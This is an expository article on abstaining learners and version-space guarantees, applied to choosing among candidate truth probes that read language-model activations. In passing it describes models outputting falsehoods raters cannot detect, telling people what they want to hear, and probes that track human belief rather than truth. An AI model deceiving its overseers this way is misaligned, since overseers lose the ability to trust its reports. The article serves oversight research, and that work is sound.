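# Abstaining when consistent hypotheses disagree: version spaces, knows-what-it-knows learning and candidate truth probes

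## Truth probes and the problem of several surviving candidates

In machine learning, an abstaining learner is an algorithm that may output "I don't know" instead of an answer. Some abstaining learners keep every rule that fits the answers known so far. They answer a new question if all of those rules give the same answer, and abstain otherwise. Theorems bound how often such a learner can be wrong and how often it has to abstain. This policy interests AI safety researchers because they face a similar problem. They want to know which of a language model's statements are true, including those that no person can check.

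In this theory, a *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer to every possible question. If the only answers are true and false, a hypothesis sorts every statement into one of two piles. A *label* is the correct answer to one question. The learner sees some questions with their labels (the training questions) and then has to answer others without them (the test questions).

Labels can fit more than one hypothesis. Suppose the training images show only house cats and dogs. A hypothesis that counts wild cats as cats fits every label, and so does one that excludes them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this example in the 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Taylor also drew eight labelled points and four boundaries that each separate the positive points from the negative ones. A new point falls on the positive side of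 some boundaries and the negative side of others.

*Realizability* is the assumption that one of the hypotheses being considered gives the right answer to every question, including the test questions, though no one has to know which hypothesis it is. Taylor called this assumption one of the theory's main problems, because a hypothesis has to fit inside a head and the universe is too large to fit. The standard guarantees nevertheless assume it.

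### Truth probes

Language models sometimes output false text, and Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, traced part of this to training. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may output falsehoods that the raters can't detect. Anyone can label "22 + 59 = 237" as false, but far fewer people can label a claim about a long program or an untested drug, and perhaps nobody can label some claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, worry that ordinary training on such questions would produce models that tell people what they want to hear. *Trusted labels*, answers that the overseers have good reason to believe are correct, are therefore scarce for the questions where a model's help would be most valuable.

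A truth probe bypasses the model's output. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text, and returns a probability that the text is true. In the usual linear form,

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the vector of activations for the text x, θ is a direction in the same space, b is a constant, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b. Cut the output at 0.5 and the probe becomes a hypothesis in the sense above. It is only a *candidate* truth probe, though, because a classifier with this form may track something other than truth.

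With labels, fitting a probe is ordinary logistic regression. Burns and colleagues wanted to do without labels, and their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method completes each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"), subtracts the average activation of each group so that the final word matters less, and looks for a probe whose two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ make this loss small:

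[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term punishes inconsistency and the second punishes sitting on the fence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a noncommittal 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. (The loss is the same if every answer flips, so something else has to settle which pile is the true one. In the experiments, the test labels did.)

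### Burns's argument that the candidates are few

Consistency under negation doesn't single out truth, because what a typical person would say is also mostly consistent in this way, and representing it would be useful for a model trained on human text. Collin Burns addressed this problem in December 2022 with an argument about a future language model far beyond human ability.

The argument has four steps, each of which Burns offered as a hypothesis. First, the model will consistently represent only a small number of "truth-like" features, because few are useful to it. It helps to compute whether a sentence is true and whether a human would think so, but it rarely helps to compute whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. Second, researchers can find all of these features, perhaps by running a search like CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier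 ones. Third, one of the features is whether the input is actually true. Fourth, researchers then only have to choose among the features, and picking one of K takes log₂ K bits of information. Burns had one to three bits in mind, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) probably wouldn't be very different.

The last step is to supply those bits without labels. Burns expected that on a question only the model can answer, the "what a human would say" feature would be near 50/50 while the model's own answer would be confident, which would distinguish the two.

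Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, rejected the first step, arguing that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model to predict text from the internet. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, directly tested the related hope that at least one predictor in a varied set is the right one. They found that ensembles built on this hope helped only partly and unreliably.

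Candidate probes can be counted by their directions or by the answers they give. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) describes running CCS 20 times, with each new direction θ constrained to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that choosing among them and their combinations takes at least 20 bits. Burns replied that the directions might all classify statements the same way, since a great many planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. Burns's way of counting seems right for a learner that abstains on disagreement, because two probes that give the same answer to every question are one hypothesis, even if their directions differ. But Roger compared the directions by their accuracy on standard datasets with known answers,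 so they could still disagree on other kinds of questions.

### Why easy labels leave several candidates standing

Suppose a search has found a few candidates, and the overseers have some trusted labels. The obvious next step is to discard every candidate that disagrees with a trusted label. The remaining candidates are the *survivors*.

An overseer trusts a label because people can check it, and on questions that people can check, a careful person's verdict nearly always matches the truth. Trusted labels therefore can't distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for what a careful person would conclude. Paul Christiano and colleagues drew this contrast in 2021 when they posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of finding out what a model represents when its outputs don't show it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the contrast as one between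 a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

One of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to a laboratory version. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts in which a character called Alice sorts texts by topic. Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, and then always answers wrongly, out of a dislike of capitalism. The researchers trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. On the other topics the probes did well. On companies, almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer. Now imagine that the only trusted labels are for texts about films and animals. Both sorts of probe would pass, and the overseers would have no sign that they held two different things. (Farquhar and colleagues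 add that they don't know whether such probes really track a character's beliefs. The answers come apart either way.)

This prompt was a contrivance, but there is other evidence that models hold more than one feature of this general type. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed is nearly orthogonal to the probe for truth. Canavan and colleagues, working with statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Their set-up matches the overseers' position fairly well: a labelled set of easy questions, an unlabelled set of hard ones, and no knowledge of which other features are present. (Whether a truth direction found on easy questions carries over to hard ones is a separate dispute. Canavan and colleagues cite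 a success, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) warns that probes may settle on features that merely correlate with the truth label.)

### Inductive ambiguity identification

Alignment researchers were working on the general problem before anyone was training truth probes. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on machine learning and put "inductive ambiguity detection" first on its list of eight problems. That July, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, more fully described *inductive ambiguity identification* as the problem of training a system to notice, and to tell its users, when the training data leave the classification of a new case badly under-determined. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had posed the problem in 2014, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates it with training data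 that mark happy humans as good and suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits these data might favour human-shaped machines that mimic happiness.

Taylor and colleagues explained the problem with a well-known story that is probably a legend, since its versions contradict each other. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark. The paper adds a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

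In the tank story, "this is a Soviet tank" and "this is a bright picture" are two hypotheses that agree on every training photograph. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect the absence of Soviet tanks under cloud and request guidance. Given a bright picture of an American tank, such a system would output ⊥, the symbol for abstention, because its two hypotheses disagree. A person would then supply the label, which would rule out the brightness hypothesis. Knows-what-it-knows learning formalizes this exchange as a protocol. Taylor and colleagues had strong guarantees in mind, such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period.

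Asking a person for a label is less reliable for truth probes than in the tank case, where anyone who knows tanks can label the bright photograph. A probe for truth and a probe for human opinion disagree on the questions that people get wrong or can't judge, so the person who receives the query may not be able to answer it reliably.

### A running example with eight probes

The following eight candidate probes are an invention, as are their answers. Eight is the top of Burns's range of one to three bits.

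Candidate T tracks truth, and candidate H tracks what a typical human evaluator would say, so they agree on everything humans can check. Three more candidates track truth except for one quirk each: N gives the same answer with or without the word "not", O gives the answer that was right in 1990, and A marks as true anything a person called Alice endorses. The remaining three track the human evaluator, also with one quirk each: M marks popular sayings as true, U marks unpleasant statements as false, and D marks as true any statement with digits in it.

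The overseers can check statements 1 to 6 and can't check 7 to 9. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Statement | Correct answer | T | N | O | A | H | M | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copper is not a metal. | false | false | **true** | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| 2. Bats are blind. | false | false | false | false | false | false | **true** | false | false |
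| 3. The Sun orbits the Moon, as Alice rightly says. | false | false | false | false | **true** | false | false | false | false |
| 4. Smoking causes lung cancer. | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| 5. Pluto is a dwarf planet. | true | true | true | **false** | true | true | true | true | true |
| 6. The Moon is 1,203 kilometres from the Earth. | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | false | **true** |
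| 7. This program has a hidden security flaw. | true | true | true | true | true | **false** | **false** | **false** | **false** |
| 8. This new alloy will last fifty years at sea. | false | false | false | false | false | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| 9. This proof of a new theorem is valid. | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |

Realizability holds here by construction because T is right about everything, but the overseers don't know that. They see eight columns of answers without the names, and they don't see the correct answers for the last three rows.

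Burns expected the human feature to sit near 50/50 on hard questions, which would make it identifiable. H is harder to identify because it gives a definite answer. The example assumes that an evaluator who has to give a verdict on the program will look it over, find nothing and answer "false". If real human-opinion features behave as Burns expected, the example is too pessimistic.

There are K = 8 candidates at the start and m = 6 trusted labels. Each label eliminates exactly one candidate, leaving T and H, which agree about the proof but disagree about the program and the alloy. A vote among the original eight wouldn't have helped, because it splits four to four on both. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help either, because T and H agree on every checkable statement. A single correct label for statement 7 would eliminate H, but the overseers have no way to produce one.

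## Version spaces and answering only when every survivor agrees

After six labels have eliminated six of the eight probes, a learner still needs a rule for using the remaining two. The strictest rule is to answer only when every surviving probe agrees.

The set of survivors is the *version space*. Tom Mitchell introduced the term in 1977, and the idea behind it is that the set holds every version of the right rule that is still plausible. Write F for the set of hypotheses at the start and S for the labelled questions, each of them a pair (x, y) of a question and its correct answer. The version space is then

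V = {h in F : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in S}.

The definition has hardly changed since: *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses the same one. The *disagreement region* is the set of questions that split the survivors,

DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V},

and all the other questions make up the *agreement set*. One dissenter is enough to put a question in the disagreement region, however many survivors are on the other side.

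### The eight probes, label by label

The next table shows the running example as the trusted labels come in. The last column lists the statements, out of the nine, that are in the disagreement region at each stage.

| Latest label | Eliminated | Survivors | Abstains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | T, N, O, A, H, M, U, D | 1 to 8 |
| 1. Copper: false | N | T, O, A, H, M, U, D | 2 to 8 |
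| 2. Bats: false | M | T, O, A, H, U, D | 3 to 8 |
| 3. Sun and Moon: false | A | T, O, H, U, D | 4 to 8 |
| 4. Smoking: true | U | T, O, H, D | 5 to 8 |
| 5. Pluto: true | O | T, H, D | 6 to 8 |
| 6. Distance to the Moon: false | D | T, H | 7 and 8 |

Each label takes its own statement out of the disagreement region, since every hypothesis left in the version space gives that answer. That alone would be memorization, but a label can also settle statements that nobody has labelled. For example, N initially marks "Gold is not a metal" true and the other seven hypotheses mark it false, so the learner abstains. The label for copper eliminates N, and the learner then answers "false" about gold too.

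With all six labels, the learner answers "true" to statement 9, about the proof. This answer is useful because no overseer could have checked it. But the gain is limited. With only T and H left, the survivors agree on exactly the questions a typical human evaluator would get right, so the learner never gives an answer that the evaluator wouldn't have given. It does add a way to tell which of the evaluator's verdicts are correct.

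### Why a unanimous answer is right

The guarantee behind all this has a two-line proof. Call the right hypothesis h*.

1. h* agrees with every correct label, so no label eliminates it, and it is in V.
2. If every hypothesis in V gives x the answer y, then h* gives x the answer y, and so y is right.

The first line requires h* to be in F from the start, which is the realizability assumption, and the labels to be correct. Suppose the overseers take their fifth label from an old textbook and mark "Pluto is a dwarf planet" as false. The survivors at that point are T, O, H and D, and the wrong label eliminates all except O, the probe that gives the answers of 1990. With only one hypothesis left in the version space, no disagreement is possible, so the learner would never abstain again and would be wrong about everything that has changed since 1990.

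No probability appears in the proof. It covers any question at all, including one that somebody picked in the hope of making the learner fail. (How often the survivors agree is a different matter, and that does depend on which questions come up.)

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, built a learning procedure on this argument. They called a learner *reliable* if the program it produces outputs "Yes" only when the right answer is yes and "No" only when it is no. The program may also output "I don't know". Since a program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, they also required that, with high probability, the program abstain on only a small fraction of questions.

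Their example was the tax concept of a dependent, which is too complicated to learn in one go. A teacher breaks it into pieces and teaches one per lesson, starting with simple ones such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". Each piece is a simple combination of earlier ones, so there are few enough possible formulas for the learner to keep every one that fits.

In later lessons, the learner still needs to know whether the earlier pieces hold for each new example, but the teacher no longer supplies that. The learner works it out from its lists and discards any example on which the formulas in some list disagree. By the two-line proof, the values it computes for the remaining examples are correct, so mistakes from early lessons don't carry over into later ones. A learner that had kept only one formula per piece could not filter examples this way.

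Rivest and Sloan imagine that the finished program is given the case of a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter, where all the generations in between are dead. The program can output "I don't know" and report which piece of the definition caused the trouble, so the learner can go back to the teacher for more help with that piece.

Later researchers studied the same requirement under other names. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning" among these names.

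### No rule with certain zero error can answer more

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no rule that is never wrong can answer more questions than the rule of abstaining whenever a single surviving hypothesis dissents.

They describe an abstaining learner by a pair of functions. The function f answers every question, and g determines whether the learner outputs that answer (g(x) = 1) or abstains (g(x) = 0). *Coverage* is the share of questions the learner answers, which is the average of g over the questions. Their *consistent selective strategy* takes f to be any survivor and sets g to 1 on the agreement set and 0 elsewhere. The choice of survivor doesn't matter, because the learner answers only where all survivors agree.

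They prove in Theorem 7 that, given the same labels, this strategy's coverage is at least as large as that of any other strategy that guarantees zero error with certainty for every distribution of questions and whichever hypothesis in F is correct.

The rule abstains because the dissenting survivor could be correct. Suppose a rival rule is given the six trusted labels and answers "true" to statement 7, that the program has a hidden flaw. If T is the right hypothesis, the answer is correct. If H is right instead, the six labels are the same, since T and H agree on all of them, so the rival rule gives the same answer and is wrong. Answering "false" would be correct under H and wrong under T. Any answer in the disagreement region is wrong under at least one survivor.

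Because they define error over randomly drawn questions, El-Yaniv and Wiener also have to show that the bad case can actually come up. They construct a distribution that gives the disputed question probability ε and shares the rest equally among the m labelled ones. With m = 6 and ε = 0.1, each labelled statement has probability 0.15, and six random draws produce each of them exactly once with probability 6! × 0.15⁶, or about 0.008. So roughly once in 120 attempts the rival rule sees exactly these labels, and it is then wrong on a question that makes up a tenth of all those it will face. That is rare, but it's enough to break a promise of certainty. (The written proof covers rules that don't use randomness. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the extension to randomized rules straightforward.)

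The same proof shows that the consistent selective strategy answers every question that any certain rule answers, which is a stronger result than a comparison of totals. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, extend this point-by-point result to questions that an adversary has altered. Suppose the learner has to recover the answer to the original question, which the adversary could have moved by any distance less than η. The learner can be certain only if every point within that distance of the altered question is in the agreement set and all of these points get the same answer.

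Theorem 7 means that the overseers cannot get a certain answer about the program by further analysis of the eight columns and the six labels. To reject H, they would need a reason from outside the labels. Burns's expectation that a human-opinion feature sits near 50/50 on hard questions would be such a reason, if true. But using it adds a premise to the two-line proof, and if that premise is false, the overseers may reject T instead. The theorem rules out better coverage only at zero error, so a rule that accepts a small chance of error could still cover more.

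### Two tests instead of a list

With eight candidates, the learner can run all of them on each question and compare the answers. It can't do this with the set of all linear classifiers, which is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid listing the classifiers by using a procedure they call "lazy" because it computes nothing until a question arrives.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) already use the idea to define the disagreement region in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. The learner adds the new question to the labelled ones with the answer "true" and checks whether any hypothesis fits them all, then does the same with "false". If some hypothesis fits in each case, two survivors disagree about the question, and the learner abstains. If a hypothesis fits with only one of the answers, every survivor gives that answer, and the learner outputs it.

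Some linear classifier fits the labelled questions exactly when a flat boundary can separate the true ones from the false ones, and fast algorithms can check this. In one dimension, the boundary is a cut-off point. For example, the labelled questions might be at 2 and 3 (false) and at 7 and 9 (true).

- A new question at 8 can be true. It can't be false, because then a true at 7 would lie between falses at 3 and 8, and no single cut-off separates those. The learner answers "true".
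- A new question at 5 can be either, since the cut-off could be at 4 or at 6. The learner abstains.

There are infinitely many cut-offs between 3 and 7, and the learner never had to look at them one by one. (If neither answer can be fitted, then no linear classifier fits even the original labels, and the version space is empty.)

Truth probes are usually linear, but applying the two tests to all linear probes at once, without first searching for candidates, is useless when there are few labels relative to the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points however one labels them, as long as the points have no special alignment. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the overseers have at most 4,096 trusted labels. A new question brings the total to at most 4,097 points, so both tests succeed for every new question and the learner always abstains.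 The policy is useful here only if something narrows the set of probes beforehand, as Burns's argument for a short list of truth-like features would.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) instead narrows the set by keeping only classifiers whose score changes no faster than a fixed rate as the question changes. A question close enough to a labelled one must therefore have the same answer. The learner answers only where the labels and this constraint together force the remaining classifiers to agree. In experiments, the method often made few errors on the questions it answered, but the largest share it could answer was sometimes lower than for less strict methods.

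The same work proves that a learner can add its forced answers to the labelled set without changing the version space. This is immediate for a plain version space, because an answer that every survivor gives can't eliminate any of them. The learner therefore can't narrow the version space by training on its own output. For example, adding "statement 9: true" to the six labels eliminates neither T nor H.

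### Majorities, confidence and chance

Several more familiar policies resemble unanimity but lack its guarantee, and majority vote is the closest. Before any labels are given, the eight probes split four to four on the program. Removing N, O and A, which are near-copies of T, makes the vote four to one for the wrong answer, while removing M, U and D instead makes it four to one for the right one. T is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how many near-copies of each probe the search happened to find. A vote makes sense if every hypothesis is equally likely to be right beforehand, because the share of votes for an answer is then the probability that it is correct, but it's hard to see what would justify that assumption for a list of probes.

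Requiring unanimity makes the answers much less sensitive to the list of candidates. Adding a candidate can turn an answer into an abstention, but it can never reverse an answer. Removing any candidate except the right one can turn abstentions into answers, and those answers will be correct. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a rule between unanimity and majority vote, which follows the majority when few candidates disagree and allows a limited number of errors.

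Many practical systems instead use one classifier and abstain when its confidence is low. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a cut-off on confidence doesn't give the optimal rule, and a two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the point (0, 1) is labelled "true" and (0, −1) is labelled "false". One linear classifier that fits these labels has the horizontal axis as its boundary, and its confidence grows with a point's distance from that axis.

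Every linear classifier that fits the labels marks a new question at (0, 2) as true, because that point lies on the same vertical line as the two labelled points, beyond the true one. A new question at (100, 5) is higher, so the classifier is more confident about it. But a slightly tilted boundary through (0, 0) and (100, 6) also fits both labels, and it puts (100, 5) on the false side. Any confidence cut-off that lets the classifier answer the first question therefore also lets it answer the second, on which the fitting classifiers disagree. The running example has the same problem in a simpler form. T could give the program a probability of 0.99 and H a probability of 0.01, so both probes would be confident even though they disagree.

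El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest combining the two approaches by overriding any existing abstention rule wherever all the survivors agree, so that it abstains only inside the disagreement region. Under realizability the extra answers are all correct, so the combined rule does at least as well as the original. They report that this improved the usual method for linear classifiers, which abstains on points near the boundary.

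A learner may also have reason to abstain because the answer is a matter of chance. C. K. Chow analysed this case in 1957 and 1970, in some of the earliest work on abstention. Chow assumed that the learner already knows all the probabilities, and had it abstain when no answer is sufficiently more probable than the others. If the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, there is no disagreement between hypotheses that a label could resolve, and the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next.

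Statement 8 could have been a question of this sort. The running example gives it a fixed answer, but whether an alloy lasts fifty years at sea may depend on storms that haven't happened yet. Realizability excludes such questions, because no hypothesis can be right about them every time. The unanimity rule doesn't detect them. If T and H both gave the alloy a 55% chance of lasting, a threshold of 0.5 would turn both outputs into "true". The learner would then answer instead of abstaining, and even if 55% were exactly correct, it would be wrong 45% of the time on questions like this one.

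## How much goes unanswered when questions are random

Under realizability, a learner that answers only when all survivors agree is never wrong, but it could abstain on almost everything. How much it answers depends on which questions come up. The simplest assumption is that the m labelled questions and all later ones are independent random draws from a single distribution. Coverage is then the probability that a new draw is in the agreement set. The overseers in the running example can label only what people can check, so for them the results below apply only to other checkable statements, not to the program or the alloy.

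### Eight candidates and a few dozen labels

For a finite set of K hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove in their Theorem 8 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Here δ is the allowed chance of an unlucky draw, in which the labelled questions happen to miss the places where the candidates differ. Such a draw only reduces the share of questions that get answered.

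For K = 8 and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is 5.55 and ln 20 is 3.00, so the learner abstains on at most 8.54/m of the questions. That guarantees coverage of about 83% with 50 labels and about 96% with 200. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates at the same δ.

| Candidates (K) | Coverage at m = 50 | Coverage at m = 200 | Labels needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 98% | 44 |
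| 8 | 83% | 96% | 86 |
| 100 | – | 64% | 724 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 6,962 |

A dash means the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For 1,000 candidates and 200 labels, the number is 1 − 3.48 = −2.48. The formula also guarantees nothing in the running example, because eight candidates require at least nine labels and the overseers have six.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the realizable setting idealized and write that formal guarantees give practitioners limited guidance, since real data are finite and real models are often misspecified. Theorem 8 holds for finite data, whether there are 50 labels or 50 million, but it assumes that one of the eight candidates is exactly right, so misspecification is a real objection to it.

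### The proof

For a fixed share ε, a group of candidates is *divided* if its members fail to all agree on more than ε of all questions. When they disagree on a labelled question, at least one member contradicts the label and is eliminated, so the whole group survives only if its members agree on every labelled question. They all agree on a single random question with probability less than 1 − ε, and on all m random questions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

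The survivors are themselves a group, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. K candidates can form 2^K groups, or 256 if K is 8. Adding up the chances, the probability that any divided group survives whole is at most 2^K · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the surviving hypotheses disagree on at most a fraction ε of the questions, and the learner abstains only on those. With K = 8, m = 50 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.171, since 256 · e^(−8.54) is 0.05.

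(There is a little slack in this. The right hypothesis always survives, so only the 128 groups that contain it matter. Counting those alone replaces K with K − 1 and raises the guaranteed coverage at 50 labels from 83% to 84%.)

### Why the bound grows with K and not with its logarithm

A learner that never abstains needs far fewer labels. It can pick any survivor and use it to answer every question. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is then at most (ln K + ln(1/δ))/m, by a 1988 bound of David Haussler's that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote. For 1,000 candidates and 200 labels, this limits the error to 5%. The same 200 labels do not guarantee any coverage for a learner that must never be wrong.

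The difference comes from the sums in the two proofs. Haussler's bound sums probabilities over K single hypotheses, which gives a ln K term, while Theorem 8 sums them over 2^K groups of hypotheses, which gives K ln 2. This comparison leaves open whether a proof that avoids summing over all the groups could bring back the logarithmic dependence on K.

El-Yaniv and Wiener rule this out with a class of *singletons*. There are K special questions, and each of the K hypotheses marks exactly one of them true and everything else false. All the special questions have the same small probability, and one further question, which every hypothesis marks false, takes up the rest. Until the one true question comes up, every label is "false" and eliminates at most one hypothesis. Corollary 13 puts a number on this. For any m and K, and any δ up to 1/4, there are probabilities for the questions such that,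 with probability at least δ,

coverage ≤ 1 − (K − (16/3) ln(1/(1 − 2δ))) / (8m),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For K = 1,000, m = 200 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 38%, so at least one draw in 20 leaves the learner silent on more than 62% of questions. No other rule with certain zero error can do better, since none covers more than the unanimity rule does. For eight candidates and 50 labels the same formula gives 98%. The best possible guarantee in that case is therefore somewhere between 83% and about 98%.

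Truth probes could behave the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. One, T, is always right, and each of the other 999 is wrong on a separate thousandth of all questions. Each label eliminates at most one candidate, so at least 799 flawed ones remain after 200 labels. The learner abstains whenever one of them is wrong, which is on at least 79.9% of questions, even though every remaining candidate is right at least 99.9% of the time.

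Burns thought that needing ten bits to pick out the right feature wouldn't be very different from needing three. That seems fair for a learner that only has to pick a good feature, because the number of labels it needs depends on the logarithm of K, the number of candidates. But if the learner has to be certain, going from three bits to ten (from 8 candidates to 1,024) raises the number of labels that guarantee 90% coverage from 86 to 7,128.

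A short counting argument shows more directly where K comes from. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) uses a similar step in one of its proofs. If the m labelled questions and the new one are put in random order, each of the m + 1 is equally likely to come last. The learner abstains on the last question only if some candidate is right about all the others and wrong about that one. Each candidate can do this for at most one question, and one of the K candidates is never wrong, so at most K − 1 of the questions could cause an abstention by coming last. On average, then, the learner abstains on at most (K − 1)/(m + 1) of new questions. For eight candidates, this bound is 7/7 after six labels, which guarantees nothing, and 7/51, or about 14%, after 50.

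Each label in the running example eliminated a probe that no other label could. Without the label for Pluto, for instance, O would have survived. But when candidates are wrong about the same things, one label can eliminate many of them, and K overstates the difficulty.

Wiener and colleagues measure this with the *version space compression set size*, written n̂, which is the number of labels in the smallest subset that would leave the same survivors. In the running example n̂ is 6. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with labels at 2 and 3 (false) and at 7 and 9 (true), the labels at 3 and 7 do all the work, so n̂ is 2 however many cut-offs there are. With probability at least 1 − δ, Wiener and colleagues prove, the learner abstains on at most

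(10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ)) / m

of the questions. Take 1,000 possible cut-offs and 2,000 labels. Theorem 8 guarantees a coverage of 65%, while this formula with n̂ = 2 guarantees 91%, and would do so for a million cut-offs too. For short lists, though, its constants are too large to help. With n̂ = 6 and 200 labels it is empty, where Theorem 8 gives 96% for eight candidates. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, later removed the logarithm that multiplies n̂, which leaves an abstention rate of order (n̂ + log(1/δ))/m. (The disagreement coefficient is another way to take account of how the candidates' errors overlap.)

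### Candidates chosen after seeing the labels

The proof of Theorem 8 sums probabilities over the groups in a list, which must be fixed before anyone draws the labelled questions. If the labels influenced the choice of eight candidates, the correct number of candidates to use in the theorem may be far higher than eight.

Suppose a search goes through a million junk probes whose answers are coin tosses, independent of the truth and of one another. With 15 trusted labels, each junk probe has a 1 in 32,768 chance of fitting them all, so about 30 of them do. The search returns seven of these together with T. With K = 8 and m = 15, the formula gives a coverage of at least 43%. But the seven junk probes' answers to new questions are also coin tosses, so all seven match T on only one question in 128 on average, which puts actual coverage below 1%.

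The labels eliminated none of the eight probes, because a probe had to fit the labels to get on the list. The proof relies on a divided group surviving m random questions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and that bound doesn't apply to a group picked because it had survived. The correct value of K is a million and one, for which the formula gives no guarantee.

Leaving out T would be worse, because eight lucky junk probes would still agree on about one question in 128, and half of those unanimous answers would be wrong.

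K therefore has to be the number of probes the search could have returned, whatever labels it had been given. If the search is logistic regression on the trusted labels, there are infinitely many such probes, all linear. Researchers also enlarge K when they see their candidates do badly on the labels and rerun the search with other settings, even if they never hold more than eight probes at a time.

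A search without labels, such as CCS, avoids the problem if it runs on other questions. Hiding the labels isn't quite enough, because the proof relies on the random draw of questions, and a search that has used those questions can produce candidates that depend on the draw. Overseers who want labels to guide the search can split them, using 100 to find eight candidates and 100 fresh ones to eliminate some. Only the fresh labels count towards m, so the guaranteed coverage is about 91% instead of 96%.

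### Infinite sets of hypotheses

Theorem 8 gives no useful bound when there are infinitely many hypotheses, however many labels the learner has. This doesn't matter much for cut-offs on a line, because the learner abstains only between the false and true labels nearest the cut-off, and that gap shrinks as labels come in. The learner can abstain much more when the hypotheses are straight lines in a plane.

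El-Yaniv and Wiener show this in Theorem 14 with questions that lie on two arcs. One arc is part of the circle of radius √2 around the point (2, 0), and the other is its mirror image on the circle around (−2, 0). The arcs bulge towards each other from either side of the vertical axis. The correct rule is a straight line between them, with everything on the right-hand arc true and everything on the left-hand arc false.

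The correct rule marks any new question on the right-hand arc true, but another line fits every label and marks that question false. This line is the tangent to the arc at the new question, shifted very slightly towards the centre of the circle. Because the arc curves away from the tangent, the shifted line cuts off only a short stretch around the new question, and a small enough shift makes this stretch too short to contain any labelled question. The rest of the right-hand arc stays on the true side. The whole left-hand arc stays on the false side, since a tangent to one arc never reaches the other.

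The learner has to abstain on every new question, however many labels it has seen, so its coverage is zero. By contrast, a learner that picks any one line fitting 1,000 labels is wrong on at most about 5% of questions, with 95% confidence, according to a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote from Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

The arcs are a contrivance in which every labelled question lies on the outer edge of its class. Usually many lie inside. If a true question has other true questions all around it, any line that puts the others on the true side puts that one there too, so its label eliminates nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider questions that come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points. In d dimensions, the average number of points on the outer edge then grows only like (log m)^(d−1), and they derive from this that, with probability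 at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − O( (log m)^(d²) / (m · δ^((d+3)/2)) ).

For any fixed d, this tends to 1 as m grows, so a learner with infinitely many hypotheses can be certain of its answers and still answer nearly every question.

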